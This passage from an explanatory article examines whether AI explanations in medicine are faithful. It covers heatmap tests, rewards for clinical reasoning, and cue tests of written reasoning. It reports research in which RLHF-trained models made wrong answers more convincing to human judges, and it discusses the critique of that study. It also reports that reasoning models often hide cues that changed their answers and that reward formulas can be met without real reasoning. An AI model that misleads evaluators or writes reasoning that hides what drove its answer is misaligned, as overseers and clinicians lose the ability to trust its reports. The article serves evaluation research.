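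Hind and colleagues tested TED on noughts and crosses, using simple rules to supply both the best move and the reason for it (win, block, threaten or take an empty square). TED's predicted reason matched the supplied one in 96.3% of test positions, and training on the reasons raised its accuracy on moves from 96.5% to 97.4%. On about 10,000 loan applications, its reasons matched the supplied ones 99.4% of the time, but the researchers had generated those reasons from two rules and changed any loan outcome that disagreed with the rules. They write that TED does not try to probe a model's reasoning, and they list among its advantages that a company need not reveal its algorithm. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) extended the framework to odours and skin cancer, and reported that models learned the explanations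 reliably and sometimes made better predictions as well.

### A "dermatologist-like" melanoma system

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that also learned from experts' reasons but has a different structure. The study used 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and ordinary moles with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Fourteen dermatologists explained the diagnoses by choosing characteristics from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns" or "polymorphous vessels", and outlining where each appeared.

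The dermatologists knew each diagnosis beforehand, because the researchers didn't want to lose data to misdiagnoses. The labels therefore record how experts justify a known answer, which may differ from how they would have reached it. They also record individual habits. One dermatologist described most of the moles as a "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. This became the system's most common explanation for moles, and many of the doctors who later tried the system disagreed with it.

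The main question is whether the system computes its diagnosis from the predicted characteristics or beside them. According to the methods, an image network called ResNet50 predicts the characteristics, and a fixed rule then gives the diagnosis, which is melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma characteristics. The network does not predict the diagnosis directly, and the training loss has no term for it. So the system computes a melanoma diagnosis from its predicted characteristics. If it detects exactly two and one of them is taken away, the diagnosis changes. (One sentence in the methods mentions an output layer with a single neuron, which doesn't fit a network that predicts a whole list of characteristics. The rest of the description is consistent, but a buyer should check the code.)

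This structure, a relative of the concept bottleneck models discussed later, removes the gap that the joint loss leaves open. Three smaller gaps remain.

The rule counts only melanoma characteristics. When the system calls a lesion a mole, it may display a mole characteristic such as "only one pattern and only one colour". Under the published rule, however, it makes that diagnosis because it found fewer than two melanoma characteristics, whether or not the mole characteristic is present. The displayed characteristic is still a sensible reason to call the lesion a mole, since the two findings usually occur together.

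The screen may also leave out part of the basis for a diagnosis. Doctors saw the characteristics whose calibrated score was above 0.7 or, if none scored that high, only the highest-scoring one. If a melanoma diagnosis was based on two characteristics that both scored below 0.7, the doctor would see only one of them.

The most important gap lies between the image and the characteristics. An output with the name "grey patterns" has learned to agree with dermatologists who chose that phrase, and it may do so by detecting grey patterns or something that tends to accompany them. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second loss:

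L = λ_C · L_C + λ_A · L_A

L_C measures errors in the predicted characteristics. L_A measures how poorly the network's heatmap for each characteristic overlaps with the region the dermatologists outlined. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients to estimate which parts of an image raised an output. The researchers weighted L_A ten times as heavily as L_C (λ_A = 10, λ_C = 1).

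The training raised the heatmaps' average overlap with the regions that clinicians marked to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary classifier. The heatmaps were also much more concentrated on the lesion than on the surrounding skin, where rulers and pen marks usually appear. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that the system relies less on such artefacts. It is some evidence, but it is weaker because the training aimed for the same result. A network can improve its overlap by using the marked region more, and perhaps also by changing its gradients in ways that make the heatmap look better.

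Chanda and colleagues checked faithfulness separately by replacing the pixels that the heatmap marked as important with random values and measuring how much the output score changed, for a range of cut-offs. This tests whether the highlighted region matters to the model, but not whether the words are right, because scrambling a region destroys its grey patterns along with everything else in it. To check the words, someone would have to remove only the grey patterns and see whether the score fell.

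The paper also compares the characteristics chosen by the system with those chosen by clinicians. The average overlap was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. By this measure, the system's explanations are about as expert-like as they could be, given how little the clinicians agreed with one another. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, against 80% for the ordinary classifier, so the added structure did not visibly reduce accuracy on this test set.

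### Having a second model write the reasons

A developer who already has a classifier can ask a language model to explain the classifier's outputs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this in experiments with the public and primary care doctors. One neural network told melanomas from moles, and another identified a wider range of skin diseases. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then wrote reasons for the networks' predictions.

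The classifier turns the photograph into a label, and GPT-4V writes an explanation from the photograph and that label. Since GPT-4V receives no information about the classifier's internal computation, its explanation can match the classifier's reasons only by coincidence. If the developer substituted a classifier that relied on rulers beside the lesion but returned the same label, GPT-4V would receive the same input. This method is a modern version of the reconstructive explanation that Wick and Thompson defended.

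In one case from the experiments, the classifier wrongly predicted melanoma for a dysplastic naevus, an unusual but non-cancerous mole. Doctors and patients often check for melanoma by looking for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter. GPT-4V's explanation fitted the mole to these criteria, noting, for example, that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented a clinical sign. It more often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see, so an explanation can support the wrong diagnosis while containing almost no false statements.

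Three dermatologists compared each explanation with the image and rated it for correctness and informativeness, so the correctness score measures groundedness. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate.

To see how much such a writer depends on the label, the developer can give it the same photograph twice, once with "melanoma" and once with "mole", and compare the explanations. If both are convincing, a convincing explanation is little evidence for either diagnosis. The developer could also show both to the doctor, labelled as arguments about the patient rather than as the classifier's reasons.

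### Rewarding reasoning text for clinical quality

A chain of thought can influence the model's answer, which GPT-4V's explanations could not do. But the model can still read the question while it writes the answer, so the question can also influence the answer directly. Training may strengthen either influence.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters to answer medical exam questions. It first imitated reasoning by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward for each response:

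r = 10 · r_accuracy + r_clinical + 0.5 · r_consistency

The accuracy reward is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. The clinical reward is 1 if the response has a diagnostic section with an intuitive and an analytical part, followed by a conclusion. The model gets another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the diagnostic section. The consistency reward is the share of useful tokens (word fragments) in the response, which discourages irrelevant text. The maximum is 12 points.

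No part of this reward requires the answer to depend on the reasoning. A model could get all 12 points by choosing an option at once, filling in the two sections to suit it and adding a cross-reference. The reward also doesn't check whether the medical statements are true. Even with a weight of 10, accuracy doesn't always affect what the model learns. The model writes five responses to each question, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the five. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the accuracy reward cancels out, and the model learns only about format, cross-references and irrelevant text from that question.

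Gu and colleagues report large gains in "medical faithfulness", by which they mean groundedness. Two other language models counted the distinct claims in each response that were relevant, accurate and consistent with the case. On the MedQA exam questions, the average count rose from 6.4 for the original model to 13.0 for the finished one, and accuracy rose from 42% to 53%. Unsupported claims also rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.76 per response. On the harder MedXpertQA questions, the finished model averaged nearly 11 supported claims per response but got about five out of six questions wrong. Because these are counts rather than rates, a longer response can score higher by including more claims. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' judgments may differ from people's.

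One of their examples shows that a model's reasoning may not match its answer. A woman with lymphoma had received radiation for breast cancer years earlier, and the question asked which risk factor was responsible. A version of the model rewarded almost only for accuracy in training wrote that radiation was a big risk factor, then chose "previous breast cancer". The version trained with the clinical reward chose radiation, and its text agreed. This response is better, and a reader can follow it, but the text and answer would agree whether the reasoning led to the answer or the model wrote the reasoning to fit it.

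Researchers have also developed rubrics for scoring clinical reasoning, which developers could easily turn into rewards. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose scoring responses from 1 to 5 in seven domains: factual accuracy and groundedness, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. They state that a score is a judgement about the response and not direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

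*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, reviews instruments from medical education and AI research in search of a broader solution. They found that faithfulness was the most weakly covered dimension, with a single clinical study that tested it by removing reasoning steps. Checklists, they write, "verify what is stated, not why it was stated". Tools for assessing medical students mostly rest on the assumption that what students write is a meaningful account of their thinking. Clancey's work with MYCIN's experts had already made that assumption doubtful for people, and it is more doubtful for a language model.

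Two findings in the review bear on using such scores as rewards. In a study of long expert-level texts, models covered more than two thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. In a study of five difficult clinical scenarios, models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. A reward that counted every item equally would therefore be high for text that looks thorough but misses what matters most. Penalising the content of reasoning text has a similar weakness, because it can change the text without changing the behaviour.

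### Rewarding human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the responses include explanations, training favours explanations that people find convincing, even though those people may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

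In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. Some of their models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice, while others wrote computer programs. The researchers trained one question-answering model with a reward model based on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming models for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly used simple tests to check programs.

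They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Each judge had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and did not know whether the response came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose and the judges made more mistakes.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
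|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change reflects how the responses were presented rather than how often they were wrong. Before RLHF, a faulty argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence looked more relevant. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

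Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The language model received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have detected the improvement if it had.

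Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended on several parts of the set-up. The original paper's first author told them that the omission was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

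The critique makes the size of the effect very uncertain, at least for the questions, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming models, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short too. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

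*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers related evidence from other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a marketplace scenario, all four measured kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These results support the same concern but aren't a replication, since the reported measurements don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

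In the disputed design, the reward model isn't given the passage, so it can only score how an argument sounds. A doctor who rates a medical explanation without the scan or the patient's record has the same limitation. Giving the doctor those sources, and time to use them, would make the ratings a better guide to correctness and groundedness, but not to faithfulness.

### Questions for a developer

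These questions should reveal which of the methods a developer used and where the explanation could separate from the answer.

- What information does the part that produces the explanation receive? If it gets only the image and the final answer, it has no access to the model's reasons.
- Does the system compute the answer from the stated reasons? A developer who says yes should be able to change one reason by hand and show the answer changing as the design predicts.
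- Who wrote the reasons used in training, did they already know the answer, and how often did they agree? One person's habits can become the system's standard explanation.
- What exactly did the training reward or penalise, and with what weights? The formula is more informative than a statement that the developer "optimised for faithful reasoning".
- Could the people or models that graded the explanations see the scan or the record, and how long did they have?
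- What happens when the explainer has to defend the opposite answer for the same patient?
- Which reasons does the screen leave out? A cut-off chosen for readability can hide a factor that decided the answer.
- What does "faithful" mean in the product's documents? If the evidence is agreement with experts, with the record or with a rubric, the developer hasn't yet tested faithfulness to the model.

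## Testing heatmaps

A developer's answers can rule out some explanations, but finding out whether the rest are faithful requires tests. Heatmaps are well suited to testing because anyone with full access to a model can erase part of an image or scramble the model and see what happens.

### How gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM work

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. If S is the score that a network gives to a diagnosis such as pneumonia, the software computes for each pixel x_i

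E_i = ∂S / ∂x_i

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which is a good description of the model.

A deep network is harder to describe this way, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one image. If the score has levelled off, making an opacity slightly fainter may barely change it, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the opacity would change the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Another method, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative gradients as it works back through the network,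 and its heatmaps look cleaner.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on a coarser scale. It is designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records where the filter responded. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, by averaging the gradient of the score over the grid:

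α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis before its conversion to a probability, A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM then adds the weighted maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose the invented X-ray classifier had two 2×2 feature maps. One has a 1 in the lower left cell, where the opacity is, and the other has a 1 in the upper right cell, where the scanner marker is. The average gradients are the classifier's weights, 0.5 for the opacity and 3 for the marker. The heatmap is therefore 3 over the marker, 0.5 over the opacity and 0 elsewhere, which faithfully represents this model.

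Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so it can't show findings that counted against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because they wanted only the regions that support a class, and they found that heatmaps located objects less well when negative totals were kept. The grid is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is more than 140 pixels wide.

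A heatmap also doesn't show what the model responded to inside the bright area. Rizzo and colleagues treat such output as evidence, which becomes an explanation only when somebody interprets it. A bright area over the lower lung could come from an opacity, a rib or a tube, so a reader who assumes it was the opacity is adding an interpretation.

### Randomising the model's weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. If a heatmap has barely changed once all the weights are random, it can't be describing what the network learned.

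Plain gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. In a companion test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing true about digits.

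Some results depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. The method therefore looked sensitive to the randomisation only when they kept the signs in the comparison.

Later critics accepted the principle but doubted that the test measures it well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the original images mostly contained one centred object. Even a random network responds more to a digit than to the empty background, so its heatmap may resemble the trained network's even when both are faithful. They built tasks that ruled this out. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation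 passed the test on these tasks and highlighted the correct photograph. Chest X-rays have similar layouts, so the same problem could well affect tests on them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the usual similarity score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is very low for pairs of unrelated noisy images, so methods that produce noisy heatmaps, such as plain gradients, pass the test easily. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore some part of an image, the layers above can't respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that part dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer may hardly change the scores.

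Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with a test that covers parts of the image. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the weight test but predicted the effect of covering regions considerably better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. A buyer who relied on only one of these tests could reject the method that does better on the other.

Two of these critics then helped to repair the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, average each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes much of the noise, and randomise the network from the bottom up. Their other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

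score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

A faithful method should score above zero, because there is nothing coherent in a random network to display. Averaging out the noise slightly reduced the largest gap in similarity between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to explain a small part of the differences between methods. No method was best on every task, and none came close to the behaviour expected of a perfectly faithful method.

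Recent papers still run the weight test, but the result can depend on how the heatmaps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer for medical images that produces its own heatmap. After randomisation, the brightest tenth of the image overlapped with the original brightest tenth by only 0.109, and chance alone would give 0.10. The two heatmaps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth heatmaps without negative values. For example, the rows (10, 9, 9, 9) and (9, 9, 9, 10) peak at opposite ends, yet their cosine similarity is 0.997.

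*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that heatmaps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after randomisation. That is worrying, but the test randomised only the last three layers, which is the procedure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fully randomised the model because its heatmaps looked like an edge detector's output. On 100 photographs, the heatmaps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.278 and selected almost entirely different regions, so the resemblance to an edge detector was superficial.

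*LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, scores how much each layer of tissue influenced a model. In its test, randomising the network significantly lowered the scores on average. This is limited evidence that the scores reflect what the model learned, because a random network could give every tissue a lower score and still rank the tissues in the same order.

Anyone running the test should therefore randomise all the weights and compare the heatmaps in at least two ways, including one restricted to the brightest regions. A pass shows little more than that the heatmap depends on the model in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

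### Deleting the highlighted region

A more direct test is to erase what the heatmap highlights and measure how far the model's output falls. The tester can erase one region or, in incremental deletion, erase regions in order from most to least important and plot the output at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should drop early. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important regions first, so the output should rise early.

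Incremental deletion helps when the evidence is duplicated. If both lungs contain an opacity and either is enough for the model to diagnose pneumonia, erasing one will barely change the model's output, even though it used both.

Erasing a region creates an image unlike any in the model's training data, so a black rectangle may lower the score either because it removed the evidence or because the model responds strangely to black rectangles. The problem is worse on X-rays, where air appears black and a black patch can look like a finding. Binder and colleagues fill the gap with a blurred copy of the same region, which looks more natural. But a large opacity can remain visible after blurring, so this method may remove too little.

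Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90, and the heatmap highlights a tenth of the image. One safeguard is to erase the highlighted region, then erase other regions of the same size instead, and compare the results.

| Filling | Score with the highlighted region erased | Average score with another region erased | Extra fall due to the highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
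| Blurred copy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

A tester who used only black patches would report a fall of 0.50, but 0.30 of that occurs wherever the patch is placed. Results with both fillings suggest that the highlighted region matters, with an effect of about 0.13 to 0.20.

Another remedy is to retrain the model. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the "remove and retrain" test proposed by Hooker and colleagues. The tester erases the top-ranked pixels from all the training images, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures its performance. Because the new classifier has been trained on images with erased patches, the patches themselves no longer disrupt its predictions. If it performs much worse than the original, the erased pixels probably contained information the task requires.

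Retraining measures how well a new classifier can do without the erased regions, which may differ from how much the original model used them. Suppose a faithful heatmap points to the scanner marker, and the tester erases the marker from every training image. The new classifier may learn to look for opacities and do almost as well, and the small loss in accuracy would make the correct heatmap look wrong. The test can also err in the other direction, because the shape of an erased patch may itself reveal the diagnosis. It also takes a lot of computation, since each heatmap method needs its own new classifiers. Retraining is therefore more useful for comparing methods in research than for judging one hospital's heatmaps.

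Deletion and weight tests can also disagree about current medical models. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods, RISE and a form of attention rollout, did well when the researchers altered the images, but their heatmaps barely changed by cosine similarity when the researchers randomised the model's weights. The researchers therefore interpret the good results cautiously. Caution seems better than rejecting the methods outright, because the brightest regions did move.

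### Comparing the heatmap with a radiologist's outline

Many medical papers skip these tests and instead check whether the heatmap covers the disease. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the area where the heatmap and a radiologist's outline overlap by the total area they cover. A simpler one is the "pointing game", which counts a hit when the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the outline.

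These scores measure plausibility. For example, the invented classifier that relies on the scanner marker might receive an image divided into 100 squares. A radiologist outlines an opacity covering 10 squares, and the marker covers 4 in a corner. One heatmap highlights the marker, and another highlights 20 squares of the lower lung, including the whole opacity.

| Heatmap | Intersection over union | Pointing game | Fall in the probability of pneumonia when the tester erases the feature it covers |
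|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0 / 14 = 0 | Miss | 61 percentage points |
| Lower lung | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | Hit | 6 percentage points |

The faithful heatmap gets the worst possible score, and the misleading one scores well. A low score can therefore mean that the model relies on something irrelevant, that the heatmap misrepresents the model, or both. A developer who rejects heatmaps for low overlap may first discard the ones that reveal a shortcut.

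Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran both kinds of test on eight heatmap methods. They used 10,675 chest X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 from a dataset on pneumonia. To measure localisation, they treated each pixel's brightness as a prediction that the pixel was diseased, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They compared the heatmaps with networks trained to locate the disease and with an "average mask", which combines the regions marked in other patients and is the same for everyone.

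| Method of locating the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its heatmap from whole regions instead of single pixels, located the disease significantly better than the average mask, which is the same for every patient. For two methods on the pneumonia images, heatmaps from a random network matched the marked regions better than heatmaps from the trained one.

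XRAI, which was best at finding the disease, failed the weight test on both datasets. Its regions follow structures in the image, which may help it outline a lung regardless of what the model has learned. Five of the eight methods failed the weight test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed on the pneumonia images. Plain gradients failed on one dataset, while Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in the original study. The passing criterion may partly explain these results. Arun and colleagues required heatmaps from before and after randomisation to be less similar than heatmaps of two different patients, and that similarity threshold is already very low for a noisy method.

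They also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the heatmaps. On the pneumothorax images, even XRAI had an average SSIM of only 0.643, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to locate the disease. Heatmaps may therefore change after a software update that retrains the network. But this is only weak evidence about faithfulness, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different features.

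Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation if the aim is to show where the disease is. This is good advice as long as nobody presents the network's output as the classifier's reason. They also acknowledge that a classifier may use features outside the marked regions, such as signs of a portable scanner. Their localisation score would penalise a heatmap for highlighting those features.

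Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a fair benchmark is how well a second group of radiologists agrees with the first. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes small or irregular findings especially hard to match. Low overlap on a small nodule may therefore reflect the size of the grid cells more than the model's behavior.

Research on COVID-19 shows that heatmaps can be useful even when they don't highlight the disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes how Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues copied the approach of several published systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In the worst version of that approach, all the positive images come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so a network can classify them correctly by recognising which collection they came from. The researchers' networks did well on held-back images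 from the original data, but the school reports that their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals.

Heatmaps helped to explain why. They highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The researchers also edited images by hand and used generative networks to transform them, according to Physics World in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*. Together with the failure on outside data, these tests make a much stronger case than heatmaps alone would. Janizek warned that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many.

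Newer papers still treat localisation as evidence of explainability. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had produced them. For an ordinary 3D network explained with Grad-CAM, 37 heatmaps highlighted the slice that contained the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. These heatmaps would do little to help a doctor find the lesion. But the ratings don't show whether Grad-CAM gave a wrong picture of what the network used or the network relied on the wrong slices, and a developer would need a different fix for each problem.

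### Scoring plausibility and fidelity separately

The framework by Lago and colleagues keeps these questions apart. It assesses a heatmap on four criteria, in this order:

- Consistency is how little the heatmap changes after small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation.
- Plausibility is its overlap with an expert's outline.
- Fidelity is faithfulness, which the tester checks by randomising weights, deleting features or using a simple model whose workings are known.
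- Usefulness is whether it helps medical professionals to do their task better or faster, which only a study with users can establish.

The results go on a card that also states the intended users, the task and the known failures.

Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without exposing anyone to radiation. They compared Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to measure what each contributes, with Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps. The heatmaps' consistency varied noticeably as the dose and rotation changed, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM scored higher on plausibility and fidelity. Masking the region it highlighted made the model less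 accurate, whereas masking Eigen CAM's region made little difference.

One of their illustrations is less convincing. Masking the highlighted region left the model's prediction unchanged but altered the heatmap considerably, which they count as a sign of higher fidelity. A deletion test would suggest lower fidelity, because the prediction did not depend on the region the heatmap marked as important.

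The order of the criteria also causes a problem. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A heatmap that highlights this information has low plausibility and high fidelity. But they want a method to pass on plausibility before it moves to later stages, which could eliminate this heatmap before anyone measured its fidelity. They designed the framework for clinicians, who may have little use for such a heatmap. A developer would do better to measure fidelity first, because a heatmap that has high fidelity but looks wrong is a reason to investigate the model.

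The framework sets no pass marks and leaves them to be justified for each application. It represents its authors' views and is not FDA policy.

Consistency can mislead as well, because a heatmap that never changes is perfectly consistent. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays and ran them through a commercial prototype. They reduced its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. A tester should therefore also make changes that alter the diagnosis, and check that the heatmap changes too.

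Heatmaps can also be deliberately misleading. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that manipulated them. A manipulated heatmap can look acceptable while the model relies on something improper, so good results on examples the developer chose offer little protection. An outside tester needs the same version of the model and heatmap software that the hospital will use, and should choose the images independently.

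## Testing written reasoning with planted cues

Erasing part of an X-ray shows whether that part mattered to a classifier. Written reasoning is harder to check, because the tester usually doesn't know what really produced the answer. A cue test gets round this by supplying a cause. The tester adds a cue to the question, such as "A senior colleague thinks the answer is C", and checks whether a model that follows the cue says so. The procedure has four steps:

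1. Ask the question plainly and record the answer.
2. Ask it again in a fresh conversation, with a cue that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to the cued option.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the cue.

The result is the acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (moved answers whose explanation mentions the cue) / (all answers that moved to the cued option)

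Suppose a tester asks a model 100 medical questions, with and without a planted cue. The cue changes 40 answers to the cued option, and 14 of the explanations for those answers mention the cue. The acknowledgement rate is 14/40, or 35%. The other 60 questions don't count, since an explanation can fairly omit a cue that had no effect.

Some of the 40 answers might have moved without the cue, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. To estimate how many, the tester can ask the plain questions a second time and count the answers that move to the same options. If 5 do, the cue caused only about 35 of the 40 moves. The tester can't tell which moves were due to chance, so the corrected rate is somewhere between 26% (9/35, if all the explanations for the 5 chance moves mentioned the cue) and 40% (14/35, if none did). Turning off the randomness helps, but any extra sentence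 can change the model's answer to a close question, so a careful tester also tries an irrelevant sentence in place of the cue.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

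Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, even though developers train such models to write a long chain of thought before answering. A longer chain did not indicate fuller disclosure, since the chains that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

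*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue, such as a professor's opinion or metadata that contained an answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

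These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but better models can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. The studies used different prompts, different versions of the model, and different methods of deciding what counts as a mention.

### How the judge changes the rate

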